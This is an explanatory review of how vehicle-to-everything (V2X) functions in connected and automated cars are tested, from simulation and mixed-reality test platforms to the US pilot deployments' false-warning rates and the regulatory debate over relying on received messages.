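Lizenberg, Specka and Kemper (2026), in *Simulation as a Key Technology for V2X Applications*, describe two kinds of bench test. They work for IPG Automotive, which sells the simulator they present. A software-in-the-loop test runs the V2X function and its message-handling software with a simple model of radio range, delay and message loss. A hardware-in-the-loop test can add the rest of the communication system, down to the radio signal. The software test shows whether a car brakes correctly for a reported pedestrian, but only the hardware test can show delays in a real radio, such as the report waiting in a queue for 200 ms.

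To test radios without a street, engineers connect them through a channel emulator, a device that weakens and distorts the signal as buildings and moving vehicles would. *Real-Time Vehicular Wireless System-Level Simulation* (2020) uses one to fill a table of frame error rates for a pair of real modems. Five numbers describe each link:

- the loss of signal strength along the way
- the spread in arrival times of the reflections
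- the strength of the direct path relative to the reflections
- the frequency shift that movement causes on the direct path
- the range of frequency shifts across all paths

During a simulation, the software calculates these five numbers for every link and looks up the error rate in a table. With ten values for each number, the table would have 100,000 entries. At 1,000 frames per entry and one frame per millisecond, the modems could fill the table in about 28 hours. The table is valid only for the modems that produced it, so a carmaker that changes its radio supplier has to measure again.

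### A real car in simulated traffic

In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real car drives on an empty track or stands on a test bed while a simulator supplies the other road users. The car can brake as hard as it likes for a virtual pedestrian without endangering anyone. Rizkalla and Kliks include a design that also predicts the quality of the radio link, which works as follows:

1. A traffic simulator moves the virtual vehicles and generates the data that the real car's sensors would produce.
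2. A map of the street and its objects gives the signal paths between each sender and the car.
3. A model trained on emulator measurements predicts the frame error rate from these paths.
4. A network simulator processes the messages and drops frames at the predicted rate.
5. The car reacts, and the traffic simulator updates its position.

The losses therefore depend on how the car drives, and a recorded network trace can't reproduce that dependence. In a city scenario, the predicted error rates matched the measured ones very well. The prediction used OpenStreetMap data plus static objects that the researchers had added for that scene. For the van example, the tester would have to add the van, because a street map doesn't include parked vehicles.

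### VP-AutoTest

*VP-AutoTest* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a platform from Tongji University that mixes real and virtual road users on a test site. The real ones include 14 connected automated cars, dummies, ordinary human-driven cars, and remotely controlled vehicles with a foam body that can be hit safely. The virtual ones include background traffic from the simulator TESSNG and cars that exist only as driving software on a computer. People in driving simulators can also steer a real or virtual vehicle.

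Roadside units with cameras, radar and lidar track the ordinary cars, which have no radio, and the platform adds a copy of each to the virtual scene. The copy stays within 10 cm of the detected position, but that figure doesn't include how far the car moves before the detection reaches the platform. Cui and colleagues put the roadside units' communication latency at under 200 ms, and a car at 15 m/s travels 3 m in 200 ms.

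The platform offers three ways of aligning clocks:

| Method | Accuracy | Movement of a car at 15 m/s in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Network Time Protocol (NTP) | 10 ms | 15 cm |
| Precision Time Protocol (PTP) | 50 ns | Less than 1 µm |
| Satellite time | 10 ns | Less than 1 µm |

Synchronizing clocks lets testers measure a delay but doesn't shorten it. Even with clocks set by satellite, a position that is 200 ms old is 3 m behind a vehicle moving at 15 m/s.

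For cooperation between vehicles, Cui and colleagues distinguish four levels, which follow the SAE standard J3216.

| Level | What vehicles exchange | What the test examines |
|---|---|---|
| State sharing | Basic states such as position | Whether communication is stable |
| Intent sharing | The decisions they want to take as well | Whether they can reach agreement |
| Cooperative decision-making | Information that they turn into joint decisions | Safety and efficiency |
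| Cooperative control | Control commands | Whether control is robust |

None of these levels covers the pedestrian behind the van, whom a roadside unit would have to report. The platform tests such cases separately, as cooperation between vehicles and infrastructure. A roadside computer detects the hazard and broadcasts a warning. The car displays the warning, and its own control software determines how it responds.

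In one test, three real and three virtual cars crossed a junction using a joint decision-making method that had performed well in simulation. All six got through safely, but after about four seconds one car stopped in the middle of the junction. A real car had slowed more gently than its simulated counterpart, to keep its passengers comfortable, and this triggered the stopped car's emergency response. This fault wouldn't have appeared in a simulation where every car brakes as the algorithm expects.

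The platform uses real radios only for messages between real cars. Messages between real and virtual cars travel through Redis, a fast shared database, so a virtual car adds no load to the radio channel and lorries cannot block its messages. With three real and three virtual cars, only 3 of the 15 pairs use the radio.

### Delay from the test set-up

A mixed platform adds delays that don't exist on the road. In the van example, the car has about 5.2 m to spare if the roadside unit's report arrives one second before the pedestrian steps out. If the simulator receives the car's position 100 ms late, it triggers the report when the car is 1.4 m closer than it should be. If the report then takes another 100 ms to reach the car, the car loses another 1.4 m and has only 2.4 m to spare. With these delays, a system with a real margin of 2 m would fail a test that it would pass on the road.

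The delay can also make a result look better than it was. If the log compares the car's position from 100 ms ago with the pedestrian's current position, it overstates the gap by 1.4 m at 50 km/h, so it could show a 1 m gap when the car had already reached the pedestrian.

In *Closed-Loop Hybrid Digital Twin Platform for Connected and Automated Vehicle Validation* (2026), a V2X radio in the real car sends the car's state to a workstation running CARLA and SUMO, and the workstation sends driving commands back over the same link. This round trip adds a delay to steering and braking that a car doing its own planning wouldn't have.

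Testers can correct for a constant set-up delay by adding a known extra delay and measuring its effect. If the smallest gap is 2.4 m with a set-up delay of 200 ms and shrinks to 1.0 m when they add 100 ms, each 100 ms shortens the gap by 1.4 m. Without any delay, the gap would be 2.4 + 2 × 1.4 = 5.2 m. This doesn't work if the delay varies during a run. Bolovinou, Hadjipavlis and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception*, report that brief slowdowns of their simulator can change which simulated moment a real message is matched with. They are working on a common clock for all components. Until a platform has one, testers should log the delay of every cycle and repeat each run.

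Cui and colleagues checked their platform by repeating five kinds of scene, such as lane changes and roundabouts, with only real vehicles. They aligned the recordings from the mixed and real-only tests by dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses one recording in time to fit the other, and the movements then correlated at 0.985 or higher. The alignment allows for differences between runs, but it also removes much of the delay that the platform added, so the correlations are weak evidence that the platform reproduces timing accurately. The mixed tests showed stronger oscillations, which Cui and colleagues attribute mainly to system latency and simplified models of the background vehicles. The check used one automated car among human-driven ones, so it doesn't validate the platform's tests of cooperation.

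### Several real vehicles

Bolovinou and colleagues ran three real vehicles through a pair of T-junctions on a test track that was closely reproduced in the CARLA simulator. Two vehicles sent status messages and object lists every 100 ms, and the third sent only its status. Software merged the messages into an occupancy grid, a map in which each cell holds the probability that something is there. The track test showed that the whole process works with real messages, but the researchers measured its accuracy only in simulation, where they could control the positioning error.

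In that simulation, a single vehicle covered about a quarter of the area of interest, and six connected vehicles covered most of it. Cooperation helped most at night, when each vehicle's own sensors were weakest. Connected agents also found more of the occupied cells when positioning errors were small. At an error of 2 m, three agents found about the same share as six, and positioning was a bigger problem than darkness or rain.

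*CooperScene* provides measurements with real radios. Three cars and a roadside unit took part in 24 staged encounters among normal traffic, at junctions, motorway ramps and car parks. The researchers scored several fusion systems twice, once with an unlimited network and once with the limits of the measured C-V2X link. The table gives the average precision for cars at an IoU of 0.5 when all four agents cooperated. A single car working alone scored between 0.18 and 0.24, depending on the car and its detector.

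| System | Unlimited network | Real link | Data per frame | Time to send it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2VNet | 0.75 | 0.23 | 30 MB | 107 s |
| V2X-ViT | 0.74 | 0.52 | 1.0 MB | 10 s |
| ERMVP | 0.81 | 0.56 | 1.0 MB | 5.2 s |
| CoSDH | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.18 MB | 0.9 s |

CoSDH had the lowest score with an unlimited network and the highest on the real link, so anyone choosing between the systems from a test without a radio would have picked the wrong one. V2VNet lost almost all the benefit of cooperation. It did better with only the roadside unit (0.33) than with all three agents, because each additional sender delayed the data further.

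In another test, the cars sent only the lidar points that fell on real vehicles, which could be identified only from hand-checked labels. The data then fit within the channel's bandwidth, but the link still lost 38% of the packets, and accuracy stayed below the level reached with an unlimited network.

*CooperScene* reports timing differences of 30 to 50 ms between agents in three widely used older datasets, including V2V4Real and DAIR-V2X. Even a "no delay" test on such data therefore includes some delay.

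### False warnings in the US pilots

The largest set of published road results comes from the US connected-vehicle pilots in Tampa, New York City and Wyoming, which began in 2015. Their systems used DSRC radios and warned drivers but didn't brake automatically. Lam, Chupp and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Impact Assessment of THEA Connected Vehicle Pilot Safety Applications*, analysed 8,073 warnings from 823 vehicles in Tampa between March 2019 and June 2020. Only 508 of them, fewer than one per vehicle, came from V2V functions. For each warning with enough data, the researchers reconstructed where the vehicles were and judged whether the warning was valid.

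| Warning | Warnings checked | Valid | Most common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow or stopped vehicle ahead | 259 | 85 (33%) | Other vehicle was in an adjacent lane (161) |
| Crossing vehicle at a junction | 133 | 28 (21%) | Other vehicle was on a bridge or under one (68) |
| Hard braking ahead | 16 | 15 (94%) | Other vehicle was on an adjacent road (1) |

The difference between the first and last rows probably has more to do with the rules for a valid warning than with the software. A hard-braking warning counted as valid if the other vehicle was in the same lane or an adjacent one, so the software didn't need to identify the exact lane. For a forward-collision warning it did, and a positioning error of 2 m is enough to pick the wrong lane. Half of the junction warnings were false because the two roads crossed at different heights, a fault that a simulator with a flat map can't reproduce.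 If the forward-collision function had braked instead of warning the driver, 174 of its 259 interventions would have been unnecessary.

Some vehicles logged warnings without showing them to drivers. On average, drivers braked 1.1 s after a forward-collision warning that was shown and 1.2 s after one that was only logged. None of the measured differences was statistically significant, but the comparison used only 63 warnings and could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

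New York's pilot was larger, with about 3,000 city vehicles and 12 buses, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program (2024 Update)* (2024). The department reports that tall buildings, tunnels and elevated roads disturbed satellite positioning, so suppliers added data from the vehicles' internal networks and dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading.

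*Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program Independent Evaluation* (Balke, Simek and Rafferty, 2022) compares simulated and measured results for New York. In simulation, the warnings increased the time to collision between vehicles, but the field data showed no significant effect. In the field, however, red-light violations fell by 41% with a warning, and near-crashes fell by 25% with forward-collision warnings. The warnings may therefore help, as the simulation predicted, but not by increasing the time to collision.

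The U.S. Department of Transportation found that 38% of drivers surveyed in New York said the alerts helped them drive more safely, while about 40% were concerned about false alarms. Drivers learn to ignore a warning that frequently gives false alarms.

### Equipment, certificates and versions

Balke and colleagues report that all three sites found the technology less mature than suppliers had claimed. A review of the Tampa pilot, which *USDOT*, an article in the AASHTO Journal, describes, concluded that its planners had "significantly underestimated" the complexity of field testing and integration. Many of the problems lay outside the functions that a driving simulator tests:

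- **Maps:** In Tampa, inaccurate maps and loss of heading produced wrong-way warnings for vehicles driving the right way.
- **Certificates:** Several sites tuned their functions with message security switched off. When they switched it on, some functions stopped working as intended. Certificate problems also caused roadside units to malfunction.
- **Antennas:** A position that suits a car doesn't suit a heavy lorry, so each type of lorry needed its own range tests.
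- **Standards:** The message standards had gaps and allowed more than one interpretation.

Two devices can each pass their own maker's tests and still misread each other's messages. Five brands with three software versions each give 15 kinds of device and 105 different pairs. Engineers can test every pair on a bench in a day or two by replaying messages, whereas in a road trial the rare pairs would meet only by chance.

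*A City-Scale ITS-G5 Network for Next-Generation Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Mavromatis, Tassi and colleagues, 2018) reports tests of a radio network in Bristol and in rural and motorway settings. Most messages arrived, but devices with a single processor core were too slow to send them at a steady rate. A network simulator that assumes exactly ten messages a second would not reproduce this variation.

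European countries have since equipped roads on a larger scale. Rizkalla and Kliks report that the C-Roads platform has equipped 20,000 km of road with ITS-G5, for warnings about hazards, roadworks and emergency vehicles. In September 2026, the number of countries supporting a declaration on cross-border test sites for automated vehicles rose to 22, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ramps up autonomous vehicle trials with new multi-country partnership* (2026). The declaration isn't specific to V2X, but a cross-border route would expose a car to several road operators' equipment in one drive.

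### What official tests cover

Bolovinou and colleagues write that three United Nations regulations now accept virtual tests as evidence for approving a vehicle if physical tests at the same facility confirm the results. The regulations cover emergency braking (R152), automated lane keeping (R157) and driver assistance (R171). None of them is a V2X regulation. The researchers' own platform isn't ready for such approval tests because they haven't yet measured how closely its simulation matches reality.

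China comes closest to an official test of V2X functions, with the six C-V2X cases in the 2027 C-NCAP rating. The rating influences buyers, but a car can be sold regardless of its score, and six cases can cover only a few combinations of loss, latency and pose error.

The draft mandates in China and India would ensure that messages go out, but they include no test of what a receiving car does with them. In the United States, the road-safety agency NHTSA never issued the V2V rule that the pilot sites had expected. Without binding specifications in the European Union, two approved cars there may be unable to exchange messages.

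| Official measure | What it checks or requires | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| UN R152, R157 and R171 | Braking, lane keeping and driver assistance | Behaviour with late, lost or false messages |
| C-NCAP 2027 | Six C-V2X scenes | Most combinations of faults and traffic |
| Draft Chinese and Indian mandates | A radio in each new vehicle covered | The receiving car's decisions |

### Should approval count on received data?

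One position is that the car must be safe with its radio switched off, and that messages may only make it more cautious. In the van example, a car that has to stop within 12 m can drive at no more than about 36 km/h, assuming the same reaction time and braking as before. V2X then protects the pedestrian if the car's own sensors or software fail, but it never allows the car to pass the van at 50 km/h.

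The main argument for this position is that the carmaker can't control the other equipment. The Tampa results also show how often correctly received messages can lead to wrong conclusions. Having two safeguards also makes a complete failure less likely. If the car alone fails in one encounter in 1,000 and the V2X chain in one in 100, both fail together in one in 100,000, as long as the failures are independent. They aren't independent when a lorry blocks both the camera and the radio.

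The opposing position is to approve functions that depend on messages, because those functions provide much of the benefit. A platoon with 5 m gaps can't meet the first rule, because vehicles that rely on radar alone need longer gaps. Railways already depend on radio, and Rizkalla and Kliks note that communication-based train control has run urban metros since the 1980s. But cars on public roads lack two advantages of a metro, where one operator controls both the trains and the track, and a train that loses contact can usually stop without another one running into it.

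A compromise would let the car drive faster only while fresh messages confirm that the space behind the van is empty. Slowing from 50 to 36 km/h at a gentle 3 m/s² takes about 16 m, so the car depends on the link from the point where it would have to start braking until it has passed the van. An object list without a pedestrian isn't enough to confirm that the space is empty, because the roadside unit's camera may not cover it. The Collective Perception Message has a field for the regions the sender can perceive, as Lizenberg and colleagues show. The tests would have to check that field as carefully as the detections.

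Under the bonus rule, testers can run the usual approval tests with the radio off, then check that late and false messages don't make the car drive worse. Functions that depend on V2X messages need evidence for the whole chain, from the roadside camera to the brakes. If three suppliers in that chain each update their software four times a year, engineers have to decide twelve times a year whether to repeat the tests.

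The two rules also divide responsibility differently. If the car has to be safe alone, its maker is responsible for collisions that the car's own sensors should have prevented, even when a roadside unit was silent. The unit's operator is involved mainly when a false message causes needless braking. If the car's approval relies on the unit, the operator has a safety duty to every car that uses it. The operator would need to guarantee a detection rate, monitor the unit continuously and tell cars when it is out of service. Balke and colleagues found that the pilot sites needed to monitor their roadside units remotely even for warnings.

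Investigators need records of what each party sent and received. In Tampa, about 9% of the warnings lacked the vehicle data needed to reconstruct them, and the teams running the pilots had to weigh detailed records against drivers' privacy. After a collision, investigators without a log might be unable to tell whether the roadside unit failed to detect the pedestrian, the message got lost or the car didn't respond to it.
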